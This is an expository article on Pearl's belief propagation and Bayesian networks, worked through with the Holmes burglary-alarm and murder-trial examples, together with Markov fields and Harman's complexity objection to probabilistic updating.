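# Updating beliefs in parallel by message passing in causal graphs, Markov fields and ranking functions

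## What has to be computed when evidence arrives

Belief propagation is a method for revising many connected probabilities when evidence comes in. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982). Each uncertain question gets its own small processor, and neighbouring processors exchange short lists of numbers until the numbers settle. If the questions are connected in a tree, each processor gets exactly the probability that a full calculation over all the questions would give. Later researchers extended the method to graphs with loops. Daniel Hunter and others adapted it to ranking functions, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's way of grading disbelief in whole numbers.

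The standard illustration comes from Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983). Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour phones to say that she hears a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he gets ready to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. The phone call had raised his fear of a burglary, and it now falls again, although the report contained nothing about burglary, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

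Two short messages have changed at least three of Holmes's beliefs, those about the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake. On each question, he should now give each possible answer its probability given all the evidence he has received so far. After the broadcast, his probability of a burglary has to reflect both the phone call and the news of the earthquake, and it should not depend on which reached him first. These probabilities describe Holmes's information, so a burglar in the hall would assign quite different ones. *9.1 Probability*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, calls such probabilities "subjective", meaning that they belong to a subject, not that they are arbitrary.

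### One burglary and one alarm

A variable is a question with a fixed list of exclusive answers, one of which is true. "Was there a burglary?" has two answers; "which of the three suspects last held the weapon?" has three. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of answers to all the variables. Course slides from UMBC (2024), the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, contain a joint distribution for a burglary and an alarm. Its numbers are far too high for any real street but easy to work with:

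| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| No burglary | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The totals in the margins are the marginals, the probabilities of one variable with the other summed out. The probability that the alarm sounds, from any cause, is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 9.1*, derive it by ruling out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to one. If Holmes hears the alarm himself, the right-hand column of possibilities is ruled out, leaving 0.09 for an alarm with a burglary and 0.10 for an alarm without one. The probability of a burglary given the alarm is then 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. In general, P(H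 | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), where the bar means "given". The probability of an alarm given a burglary is nearly twice as high, because the same 0.09 is divided by the probability of a burglary, and 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis to compute the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In odds form, the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Before the alarm, the odds on a burglary are 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. An alarm has probability 0.9 with a burglary and 0.10 / 0.90, about 0.11, without one, so the likelihood ratio is 8.1. Multiplying gives odds of 0.9 to 1, which correspond to the same probability as before, 0.47.

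Odds suit yes-or-no questions. When a variable has more than two possible answers, the updated probability of each is its prior probability times its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that answer is true), divided by the sum of these products for all the answers. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) gives the example of a murder trial with three suspects, whose prior probabilities of having been the last to hold the weapon are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Given a fingerprint report, their likelihoods are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The products are 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum of 0.71 gives updated probabilities of 0.676, 0.254 and 0.070.

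The last notion is conditional independence, on which the whole method rests. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning Y does not change the probability of X for someone who already knows Z, that is, if P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). Suppose Holmes's neighbour phones with probability 0.7 if his alarm sounds and with probability 0.05 if it does not (she may have mistaken a car alarm for it), and suppose a burglary affects whether she phones only through the alarm. Then her call has probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635 if there is a burglary, and about 0.122 if there is none. The likelihood ratio is about 5.2, which raises Holmes's probability of a burglary from 0.10 to 0.37. But if he already knows that the alarm sounded, his probability is 0.47 and her call does not change it, because the call and the burglary are independent given the alarm.

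Evidence can also make two independent things dependent. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until we learn that the alarm has sounded, and then evidence of one changes how likely the other is. *9.2 Independence*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the example of an exam. Knowing that a student works hard doesn't tell us how intelligent she is, but if she gave insightful answers without working hard, she is probably intelligent.

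### The size of the full table

Addition and division are enough to compute any updated belief from the joint distribution, but the amount of arithmetic is a problem. Pearl remarked in 1986 that a mathematician might well see the whole problem as nothing but tedious arithmetic.

The table above has four entries. Adding the phone call splits each of them in two, making eight. For example, the 0.09 for a burglary with an alarm becomes 0.063 with a call and 0.027 without one. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the table again, so a table for n such variables has 2ⁿ entries. Someone has to supply all but one of them, and the last follows because the entries sum to one. To find the probability that one variable is "yes", the textbook method adds up every entry in which it is "yes", which is half the table.

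| Yes-or-no variables | Entries in the table | Entries to add for one marginal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 536,870,912 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

With ten variables, the sum takes almost no work. With thirty, the table of probabilities fills several gigabytes, but an ordinary computer can still do the sum. With a hundred, computing one marginal would take roughly 20 trillion years at a billion additions a second. A conditional probability requires two such sums and a division.

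Collecting the numbers for the full joint table would be just as bad. Pearl observed that people quickly judge how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a given complication, but hesitate over the likelihood of a long conjunction. He inferred that human knowledge comes in conditional probabilities over a few variables at a time, and that the joint table represents it poorly. A psychologist might want more than everyday observation to support this inference, but the case against the table doesn't depend on it, because the number of entries is reason enough to reject the table. Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning* treats the contrast as the puzzle behind Pearl's work. People glance at a cloudy sky and raise their expectation of rain with no apparent effort, although the rule they ought to follow requires computing over a joint distribution.

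Conditional independence lets a graph of direct influences replace the one big table with many small ones. In the 1970s, however, most people building reasoning programs took a different approach.

### Rules that did not combine

Expert systems were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in fields such as medicine and mineral prospecting. Their builders interviewed the specialist and wrote down what they heard as if-then rules. Many of the rules were uncertain, so the programs needed a way to calculate with uncertainty. In a passage that Nilsson quotes in *Questions and Answers*, Pearl recalled that the two main contenders were the "certainty factors" calculus and the inference networks of PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program. Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, writes in the same volume as Nilsson that people dismissed probabilities because they presumed a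 program would need exponentially many of them.

They instead used certainty factors, which were quick but unreliable. *The Certainty Factor Model*, an article that Microsoft put online in 2016, traces their flaws to a false assumption of modularity. One can apply a logical rule without considering anything else one knows, but it is not safe to apply an uncertain rule this way. In the article's version of the Holmes story, the caller is Dr Watson, a tasteless practical joker, and Holmes decides to ring another neighbour before he rushes home.

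If a second, equally reliable neighbour also reports the alarm, a program that treats each call as separate evidence of a burglary multiplies the odds by 5.2 twice and arrives at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The correct answer is 0.46. Both neighbours are reporting the same noise, so no number of calls can push the probability above the 0.47 that Holmes would reach by hearing the alarm himself. Using each result as the starting point for the next piece of evidence works, as Pearl pointed out, only if the pieces are independent of each other given the hypothesis. The two calls are independent given the alarm but not given the burglary, which is the hypothesis here.

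Looking back on rule-based systems in *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl said that their builders should have modelled the disease rather than the experts. The rules did not combine properly, and adding new ones meant undoing old ones. He also disliked being unable to prove anything about how such a system would behave.

### What Pearl set out to do

In 1982 Pearl called it a myth that a respectable computational model of inexact reasoning had to distort or ignore some part of the probability calculus. He wanted exact Bayesian answers from a machine in which each variable had its own processor. Each processor would store the current belief about its variable and exchange messages only with the processors of directly related variables. No supervisor would schedule the processors. Each could activate at any moment, read its neighbours' messages, revise its own numbers and post new messages.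 When the activity died down, every processor was to hold the correct belief, which Pearl described in 2016 as the belief you would compute if you had the time to do everything by the dictates of probability calculus.

The design drew on two models from outside probability theory. One was HEARSAY, a speech-understanding system in which separate sources of knowledge cooperated without central control. The other was a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, who argued that readers work in both directions at once, using the marks on the page to identify words and the sense of the passage to predict them. Pearl saw that Bayes' rule also works in both directions, combining prediction from causes with diagnosis from effects, and he noticed that neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR could do both.

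The geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing graphs of influences in 1921. Pearl (2014) explains in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* that users of such graphs had treated them as a compact description of a probability distribution and had done the calculations separately, by manipulating formulas. The new idea was to do the calculations by passing messages along the graph's links.

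Pearl's reasons in 1986 for keeping the work purely local were partly psychological, even though a central program with access to the whole graph could schedule the steps more cleverly. People have little short-term memory and a narrow focus of attention, yet they read and recognise scenes so fast that much of the processing must happen in parallel. This makes the design plausible as a picture of the mind, though no more than that, and Pearl and Russell later acknowledged in *Bayesian Networks* that nobody had yet designed a neurally plausible model that could do this updating. The practical reason, which seems stronger to me, is that a person can follow a step and check whether it makes sense when it involves only a variable and its immediate neighbours.

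There were good reasons to doubt that the local scheme could work. The number on a link is a fixed conditional probability, such as the 0.9 for an alarm given a burglary, and strictly it applies only when the burglary is certain and there is no other evidence. After the neighbour's call, the probability of an alarm given a burglary rises to 0.99. It seemed that the program would have to reset the numbers on its links with every new piece of evidence, which would have taken more computation than the local scheme could save.

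In 1982 Pearl singled out feedback loops as the obstacle. A stronger belief in a burglary raises the expectation of an alarm, and a stronger belief in the alarm is evidence for a burglary, so two processors that keep reporting to each other could push both beliefs up indefinitely. In Holmes's case, the neighbour's single call properly raises the probability of a burglary from 0.10 to 0.37. If the burglary processor then sends 0.37 to the alarm processor as a new prior, and the alarm processor applies the same call again, the probability rises to 0.75, as if a second, unrelated witness had called. Two more rounds take it to 0.94 and then 0.99, although Holmes has still had only one call. Pearl's remedy was to have each processor record separately how much support came from each neighbouring processor, so that it never gets its own contribution back as fresh evidence.

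## Drawing the graph and filling in the numbers

Before the processors can exchange messages, a modeller has to decide which of them are neighbours and which numbers each one stores. Pearl gave a recipe for this in 1986. The modeller lists the variables in any order and, for each one, finds the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones, so that anyone who knows the values in the set would learn nothing more about the variable from the rest. The variables in this set are its parents. If no combination of values is impossible, there is only one such smallest set. The modeller then draws an arrow from each parent to the variable and writes a table of the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents needs only its prior probabilities. The arrows always run from earlier in the list to later, so they cannot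 form a cycle. The graph and its tables together make a Bayesian network.

Holmes's story has five yes-or-no variables: burglary (b), earthquake (e), alarm (a), the neighbour's call (w, after Dr Watson) and the radio report (r). We add them to the graph in that order. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, so neither b nor e has a parent. The alarm depends on both. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning about a burglary or an earthquake doesn't change the probability that the neighbour phones, so w's only parent is a. Similarly, r's only parent is e. From here on, we replace the inflated probabilities used so far with the following more realistic ones.

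| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary (b) | none | 0.01 |
| Earthquake (e) | none | 0.001 |
| Alarm (a) | b and e | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either alone, 0.001 with neither |
| Call (w) | a | 0.9 with an alarm, 0.001 without |
| Radio report (r) | e | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0001 without |

That makes ten numbers: one each for the burglary and the earthquake, four for the alarm, and two each for the call and the report. The full table would need 31. A network of 100 such variables with at most three parents each needs at most 800 numbers, while the full table would need about 10³⁰.

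The ten numbers determine all 32 entries of the full table. Any joint distribution at all satisfies the chain rule:

P(b, e, a, w, r) = P(b) × P(e | b) × P(a | b, e) × P(w | b, e, a) × P(r | b, e, a, w)

Each factor is the probability of one variable given everything before it in the list. Since the parents screen a variable off from its other predecessors, we can cross those out:

P(b, e, a, w, r) = P(b) × P(e) × P(a | b, e) × P(w | a) × P(r | e)

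In a network of any size, the probability of a particular set of values for all the variables is the product of one entry from each variable's table, the entry that matches the values of the variable and its parents. This is the factorisation of the joint distribution. For example, the probability of a burglary with an alarm and a call, but no earthquake and no radio report, is 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.0081.

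An expert can fill in the tables one at a time, without looking at the whole, and still get a valid joint distribution, as long as the probabilities in each row sum to one. When we add up all 32 products, we can start by summing over the two values of r. Since r appears only in its own table, and each row of that table sums to one, r drops out. Then w drops out for the same reason, followed by a, e and b, and the total is one. Pearl also showed that computing P(a | b, e) from the finished joint distribution gives back the number the expert put in.

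Tables for pairs of variables, however, can contradict one another. Suppose three people are each about to vote yes or no, and an expert judges that each pair will disagree with probability 0.8. Each judgement is reasonable alone, but the three cannot all be right. At least two of the three votes must match, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree, and the average number of disagreeing pairs cannot exceed 2. The expert's figures imply an average of 2.4. Dropping one of the three tables removes the contradiction, but many joint distributions then fit the remaining two, and they give different probabilities for the third pair.

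The graph also preserves the expert's qualitative judgements when the numbers are inaccurate. Whatever numbers go into the tables above, someone who already knows whether there was an earthquake will not change their belief about the alarm on hearing the radio report.

### Tables for effects with many causes

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents has 2ᵏ rows in its table, so the exponential growth returns if an effect has many causes. Pearl answered that people think of causes in small clusters, and that the causes in a cluster usually combine in one of a few standard ways, each needing about one number per cause. The best known is the noisy-OR gate, in which each cause that is present has its own probability of producing the effect, independently of the others. The effect is absent only if all of these causes fail to produce it.

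Holmes's alarm works like this. A burglar fails to set it off with probability 0.1, and so does an earthquake. If both are present, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which gives the 0.99 in the table. The 0.001 for an alarm with neither cause covers everything that the model leaves out, such as a spider on the sensor. Modellers call it the leak. (Strictly, the leak should raise 0.9 to 0.9001 and 0.99 to 0.99001, which the table rounds off.)

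With two causes, the noisy-OR gate needs three numbers (0.9, 0.9 and 0.001) instead of four. With ten causes, it needs 11 instead of 1,024. The gate is suitable only if no cause interferes with another. If earthquakes tended to cut the power and silence the alarm, an earthquake would make a burglar less likely to trigger it. A noisy-OR gate can't represent that, because adding a cause never lowers the probability of the effect. Pearl mentions other standard patterns, including noisy AND gates and enabling factors, which do nothing by themselves but let another cause work.

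### Why causes should come before effects

The recipe works for any order of the variables, but a bad order can require many more arrows. Pearl's example is a set of coins and a detector that goes off if any of them comes up heads. If we list the coins first and the detector last, each coin has one arrow to the detector, and there are no arrows between the coins because they are independent.

If we list the detector first, the first coin depends on it. The second coin depends on both the detector and the first coin, because if the detector went off and the first coin came up tails, heads on the second becomes more likely. Each further coin needs an arrow from the detector and from every earlier coin, so every pair of nodes ends up with an arrow. With ten coins, the causal order gives 10 arrows and the reverse order gives 55.

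The reversed graph is also sensitive to small errors in its numbers, as Pearl and Russell show in a version with two coins and a bell. For a graph that starts from the bell to produce two fair, independent coins, the bell must ring with probability 3/4. Given a ring, the first coin must be heads with probability 2/3, and the second must be heads with probability 1/2 if the first is heads and with certainty if it is tails. Changing that 1/2 to 0.6 makes the second coin land heads 60% of the time after heads on the first but 50% after tails, so the coins are no longer independent. In the causal graph, a wrong number might bias a coin, but it could not make one coin depend on the other.

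Pearl used this to explain why people largely agree about which things are directly related, even though the graph depends heavily on the order of the variables. They all put causes before effects. He was tempted to speculate that human communication as we know it would be impossible without this convention, though an example with coins and a detector is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Whether or not he was right, causal order is useful in practice because it tends to keep the parent sets small and experts can usually name the direct causes of something.

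"Causal" can also mean more than a convenient order. Pearl and Russell define a causal network by what happens when someone intervenes. If a person sets a variable by hand, deleting the arrows into that variable and changing nothing else must give the correct new model. Fire → Smoke meets this condition, but Smoke → Fire does not, because making smoke with a machine doesn't start a fire. Suppose Holmes presses the test button on his alarm. The neighbour is as likely to phone as after any other alarm, but Holmes's probability of a burglary should stay at 0.01, because the button has replaced the alarm's usual causes. If he only hears the alarm, the arrows stay in place and a burglary becomes more probable.

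Updating on observations requires much less. Smoke → Fire and Fire → Smoke can represent the same joint distributions, and any two networks with the same joint distribution give the same updated probabilities. With the inflated numbers from the earlier burglary table, for example, a network could store a probability of 0.10 for a burglary, along with the probability of an alarm with and without one. It could instead store 0.19 for an alarm, with a burglary probability of 0.47 if the alarm sounds and 0.012 if it doesn't. Someone who only wants to revise beliefs can therefore treat the arrows as a record of what is independent of what, and leave open whether they are causal.

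### Reading independence off the graph

To use a graph as such a record, we need to be able to tell which variables are independent given what we already know. In an undirected graph, we check whether removing the known nodes disconnects the two variables. This test fails for Bayesian networks because of explaining away. Removing the alarm node disconnects the burglary from the earthquake, but learning that the alarm went off makes them dependent.

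Pearl's test therefore depends on how the arrows meet at each intermediate node of a path.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → call | open | blocked |
| Common cause | alarm ← earthquake → report | open | blocked |
| Common effect | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | blocked | open |

A common effect also opens if one of its descendants, the variables reachable from it by following the arrows, is known. The neighbour's call is evidence of the alarm, so it connects burglary and earthquake even if Holmes never hears the alarm. One blocked node blocks a path, and if the known variables block every path between X and Y, X and Y are independent given those variables. This test is usually called d-separation.

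The only path between the burglary and the radio report is burglary → alarm ← earthquake → report. Before the phone call, the alarm blocks this path, so a report of an earthquake should not affect Holmes's belief about a burglary. The call opens the path, and the report can now make him think a burglary less likely. If he had felt the earthquake himself, the earthquake would block the path again, and the report would not change his belief about the burglary.

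If the test finds two variables independent, they are independent whatever numbers are in the tables. Variables joined by an open path may still be independent. If the neighbour phoned with the same probability whether or not the alarm sounded, Holmes would learn nothing from her call, even though the graph would still have an arrow from alarm to call. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, proved that for every directed graph without cycles, some probability distribution has exactly the independencies that the graph displays. Therefore, no rule that uses only the arrows can find more valid independencies than d-separation does.

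Pearl used the test to find the neighbourhood that separates a variable from the rest of the network. It consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the burglary, these are the alarm and the earthquake. The earthquake is included, although no arrow connects it to the burglary, because it is a rival explanation of the alarm.

### Influence diagrams

Graphs of this kind also came from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty using explicit probabilities and values. Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the invention of the influence diagram to the mid-1970s in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). They explain in *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of the paper that set out the idea, that they wanted a description of a problem that a computer could process and people in all walks of life could understand. A full influence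 diagram also has nodes for decisions and for value. Pearl argued in a retrospective, also called *Influence Diagrams*, that the original version had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because it lacked formal foundations for tasks such as reading off independencies and computing efficiently.

Daniel Hunter, who later applied message passing to ranking functions, started from influence diagrams with only chance variables. In *Parallel Belief Revision*, Hunter (2013) notes that people often read the arrows causally, but that the diagram can also be read as showing which variables are independent given which others. His separation rule is stricter than Pearl's. Chains and common causes block a path when the middle variable is known, as in Pearl's rule, but a common effect never blocks a path, even if nothing is known about it. Hunter would therefore not conclude from the alarm network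 that burglary and earthquake are independent.

The difference affects what each node stores. In Pearl's version, the alarm's table gives its probability for each combination of burglary and earthquake, and the two causes have separate priors, which makes six numbers. Hunter stores a joint table for each variable and its parents. For yes-or-no variables with probabilities, the alarm's table has eight entries, seven of them free. The extra number allows the parents to depend on each other. If earthquakes lead to looting, the joint table can record this, whereas Pearl's network would need an arrow from earthquake to burglary, which would close a loop with the alarm. However, Hunter's diagram no longer shows whether the parents are independent, and variables with many parents need bigger tables.

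### Graphs without arrows

Some dependencies have no natural direction. For example, four houses might stand round a pond, to the north, east, south and west, each with a white or green fence. Each household likes its fence to match those of its two next-door neighbours, and no household chose first. A Markov field represents these dependencies with an undirected graph, in which each link has a table of non-negative weights called a potential. The joint probability of a combination of values is the product of its weights, divided by the sum of these products over all combinations so that the probabilities sum to one. Potentials may also cover groups of more than two variables if every pair in the group is linked.

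Suppose each pair of next-door neighbours gets weight 3 if their fences match and 1 if they don't. Four white fences then have weight 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The weights of all 16 combinations sum to 272, so the probability of four white fences is 81 / 272, or about 0.30. The weights are not themselves probabilities. Neighbours match with probability 0.79, rather than the 0.75 that a ratio of 3 to 1 would give for two fences alone, because the two fences also affect each other the long way round the pond. This makes potentials harder to get from an expert than the tables of a Bayesian network, where every entry is the probability of something the expert can think about.

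Independence is easier to read off a Markov field because there are no arrows to consider. Two variables are independent given a set of others if every path between them passes through that set. So the north and south fences are independent given the east and west ones, and vice versa.

No Bayesian network can show both of these facts and also show that next-door neighbours depend on each other. If the arrows on the ring don't form a cycle, at least one house has both its arrows pointing to it. Suppose it is the southern one. South is then a common effect of east and west, and knowing it opens a path between them, so the graph doesn't show that they are independent given north and south. Adding an arrow between east and west lets the network represent the distribution correctly, but the graph still doesn't show this independence.

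Markov fields have the opposite problem with the burglary and the earthquake. If an undirected graph links each of them to the alarm but not to each other, it wrongly implies that they are independent given the alarm. Adding a link between them fixes this, but the graph then no longer shows that they are independent when the state of the alarm is unknown. Pearl pointed out that two independent variables are thus linked merely because something else depends on both. He preferred directed graphs for this reason, which is a good one in diagnosis, where an effect often has several competing explanations.

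### Harman's objection

In the same year as Pearl's paper, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people cannot revise their beliefs by updating probabilities. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes his conclusion that it is "too complicated for mere finite beings to make extensive use of probabilities". Harman took belief to be mostly all or nothing, and his objection to updating probabilities was that it led to what he called a combinatorial explosion. As Feldman (1989) summarised it in a review of the book, a person would need prior probabilities for an enormous set of conjunctions of the propositions they might update and the evidence they might receive, too many to fit in anyone's head.

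This is the problem of the full table again, and sparse graphs are an obvious reply. Millgram (1991) makes this reply explicitly in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*. Harman relied on a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey which suggests that revising one belief in a system of n takes 2ⁿ additions. Millgram objects that this is the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other, and that most people's beliefs are not like that. His beliefs about his corner grocery bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there. Once he has settled how likely the paper is to be a genuine copy of *The New York Times*, his other beliefs about the shop are irrelevant to his beliefs about the politics.

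The reply works well against the memory part of the objection, because if each belief depends directly on only a few others, the number of probabilities to store grows in proportion to the number of beliefs. It is weaker against the calculation part, because small tables don't guarantee short calculations. Millgram cites Pearl's result that updating a singly connected network takes time proportional to its longest path. But he concedes in a note that most interesting systems of belief probably have a more tangled structure, and updating dense graphs with many loops can still take a great deal of computation. In 1990, as Greco recounts, the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact updating in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method. Cooper recommended looking for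 methods that work in special cases, on average or approximately.

Harman's alternative may not be any easier. Millgram observes that checking a set of all-or-nothing beliefs for consistency runs into the same kind of worst case. He also rejects the step from "too hard" to "not rational". An engineer who cannot build an ideal device may be sensible to build one that makes some mistakes, but they are still mistakes. Similarly, if people fall short of the probability calculus because their brains are small, that excuses them but doesn't make the calculus the wrong standard.

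Greco concedes more, accepting that rules for updating all of one's beliefs at once are so far beyond human powers as to be uninteresting. He thinks people first choose a small set of questions that matter for the problem in front of them, and then reason about those, perhaps with approximate probabilities. A poker player thinks about the standard 52 cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent holds some other kind of card. Nobody can yet explain how people choose these questions, and Greco argues that the difficulty is just as great for anyone whose beliefs are all or nothing. The alarm network is one of these small problems, and its five variables don't include whether the radio was broadcasting a play.

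## Passing messages in a tree

Pearl's 1982 method works on trees in which one variable, the root, has no parent and every other variable has exactly one. Holmes's alarm has two possible causes, so his network is not such a tree. The murder trial from Pearl's 1986 paper has the required structure and is small enough to check every number by hand.

One of three suspects is certainly the killer. Variable A is the killer, and B is the last person to hold the weapon. Given the testimony so far, the probabilities of A being the first, second and third suspect are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The killer was probably also the last to hold the weapon, so B is the same suspect as A with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The arrow runs from A to B.

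A laboratory then compares the fingerprints on the weapon with those of each suspect and reports likelihoods of (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) for B. This report is a child of B in the tree. Later the first suspect produces a strong alibi, which is a second child of A. Pearl enters it as likelihoods of (0.1, 1, 1) for A, meaning that such an alibi is one tenth as probable if the first suspect is the killer as if one of the others is.

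### Splitting the evidence at a node

If we cut the link between A and B, the tree falls into two parts. The lower part contains B and everything that descends from it, so it includes the fingerprint report. The upper part contains A, the testimony and the alibi. Let D⁻ be the evidence in the lower part and D⁺ the evidence in the upper part. B's processor stores two lists, each with one entry for every possible answer to B:

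λ(B) = P(D⁻ | B)

π(B) = P(B | D⁺)

The first list, lambda, gives the probability of the evidence below for each answer. Its entries are likelihoods, so they needn't sum to one. The second list, pi, gives the probabilities of the answers on all the other evidence, and these do sum to one. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(B | D⁺, D⁻) = P(D⁻ | B, D⁺) × P(B | D⁺) / P(D⁻ | D⁺)

Every path from the upper part to the evidence below B runs through B. Someone who already knows B therefore learns nothing about D⁻ from D⁺, and the first factor on the right is simply λ(B). The denominator is the same for every answer, so it only rescales the result. Writing BEL(B) for the updated probabilities and α for whatever factor makes them sum to one, we get:

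BEL(B) = α × λ(B) × π(B)

The multiplication is entry by entry and follows the ordinary rule of "prior times likelihood", with π(B) in place of the prior. Pearl pointed out that the expert then has to supply prior probabilities only for the root. Every other node gets a substitute for a prior from the part of the tree above it, and this substitute changes as evidence arrives there.

If a node has several children, the evidence below one child is independent of the evidence below another, given the node itself. The node's λ is therefore the product of one list from each child. In the earlier fingerprint calculation, B had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and one laboratory's report of (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) raised the first suspect's probability of having held the weapon last to 0.676. Pearl's example adds a second laboratory. If it independently reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.9), λ(B) becomes (0.24,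 0.30, 0.45) and the updated probabilities are (0.516, 0.323, 0.161). If the second laboratory had instead copied the first one's findings, multiplying the two lists would count a single comparison twice, and no calculation on this tree could reveal the mistake.

### The two messages

B's processor can't see the whole tree, so it has to build its two lists from what its neighbours send. A lambda message goes from child to parent and has one entry for each of the parent's values. B sends A the following:

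λ_B(A = j) = Σᵢ P(B = i | A = j) × λ(B = i)

For each possible killer j, the processor averages its own λ over the possible last holders i, weighting each value by the probability of i given j. The result is the probability of the evidence in B's part of the tree, given that j is the killer. In the earlier example of Holmes's neighbour, her call had probability 0.635 if there was a burglary and 0.122 if there was none. Those two numbers are the lambda message from the alarm to the burglary.

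A pi message goes from parent to child. It gives the parent's probabilities on all the evidence except what came from that child:

π_B(A = j) = α × π(A = j) × the product of the lambda messages for A = j from A's other children

B's processor turns this message into its own π with the same table as before:

π(B = i) = Σⱼ P(B = i | A = j) × π_B(A = j)

With the pi message, the numbers on the links don't need to be reset for each new piece of evidence. The message contains only evidence from outside B's part of the tree, which doesn't change the probability of B once A is known, so the original table still applies.

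A few nodes need starting values, because they lack a parent or children to supply them.

| Node | Setting |
|---|---|
| Root | π is the list of prior probabilities |
| Unobserved leaf | λ is 1 for every value |
| Observed node | λ and π are both 1 for the observed value and 0 for the others |
| Node with an uncertain report | the report becomes an extra child, which sends its likelihoods as a lambda message |

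An unobserved leaf sends its parent a list of ones, since the probabilities in each row of its table sum to one. Multiplying by ones changes nothing, so a branch without evidence has no effect on the variables above it.

Observing a node stops evidence on one side of it from affecting beliefs on the other. Suppose Holmes hears the alarm himself. The alarm's λ is then (1, 0), and with the inflated figures used for the neighbour's call, the alarm sends the burglary the message (0.9, 0.11) whether or not the neighbour phones. This agrees with the independence test, by which the path is blocked and her call is irrelevant once Holmes knows about the alarm.

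The last row of the table covers both the laboratory's finding and the alibi. Pearl calls such a report virtual evidence. Only the ratios between the numbers in the report matter, because α cancels any common factor.

### What the fingerprints do

Before the laboratory report arrives, λ(B) is (1, 1, 1), and A's message to B is the prior (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first entry of π(B) is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66, and each of the others is 0.17.

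The report changes λ(B) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.5). Multiplying by π(B) gives (0.528, 0.102, 0.085), and dividing by the sum of 0.715 gives

BEL(B) = (0.738, 0.143, 0.119)

B's processor now computes its message to A. The first entry is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the whole message is (0.75, 0.61, 0.54). Multiplying by the prior gives (0.600, 0.061, 0.054). These products also sum to 0.715, and dividing by it gives

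BEL(A) = (0.839, 0.085, 0.076)

The two sums agree because both are the probability of the fingerprint evidence, which doesn't depend on the node where we compute it. Comparing them can help us catch errors.

The fingerprint evidence weakens as it passes up the tree from B, the last person to hold the weapon, to A, the killer, because the two may be different people. It favours the first suspect over the third by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, at B, but only by 0.75 to 0.54, or about 1.4 to 1, at A.

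For some trees, a simple formula gives the rate at which evidence fades. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) treats a tree of two-valued variables in which each child differs from its parent with probability ε. If we scale a message so that its two entries sum to one, the difference between them determines the message, and each link multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a single observed leaf sends its parent a message with a difference of 0.8. If there is no other evidence, the difference falls to 0.64 after two links and to about 0.11 after ten. The paper uses only the upward messages, which are enough for the best possible prediction of the root from the leaves.

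### Why a parent leaves out the child's contribution

Leaving B's own lambda message out of the pi message to B prevents the runaway reinforcement that Pearl worried about in 1982. In Holmes's case, the reinforcement began when the burglary processor sent its new belief of 0.37 back to the alarm as a prior.

Under Pearl's rules, the burglary processor still changes its belief to 0.37, but its message to the alarm leaves out everything that came from the alarm. The message therefore contains only the original prior of 0.10. The alarm's processor already has this number, so it revises nothing and the exchange stops.

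On every link of a tree, a lambda message depends only on evidence from the child's side and a pi message only on evidence from the parent's side, so a change in one never alters the other. Pearl illustrated the process as a game with tokens. A processor that picks up a token from one link puts new tokens only on its other links. The tokens move outwards until they disappear at the edges of the tree. They can't return by another route because a tree has only one path between any two nodes.

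A parent can leave out a child's contribution in two ways. It can multiply the messages from its other children, as in the formula above, or it can send its full belief to all its children, and each child then divides out its own message. Pearl used division in the 1982 paper. With division, the parent has to prepare only one message, however many children it has.

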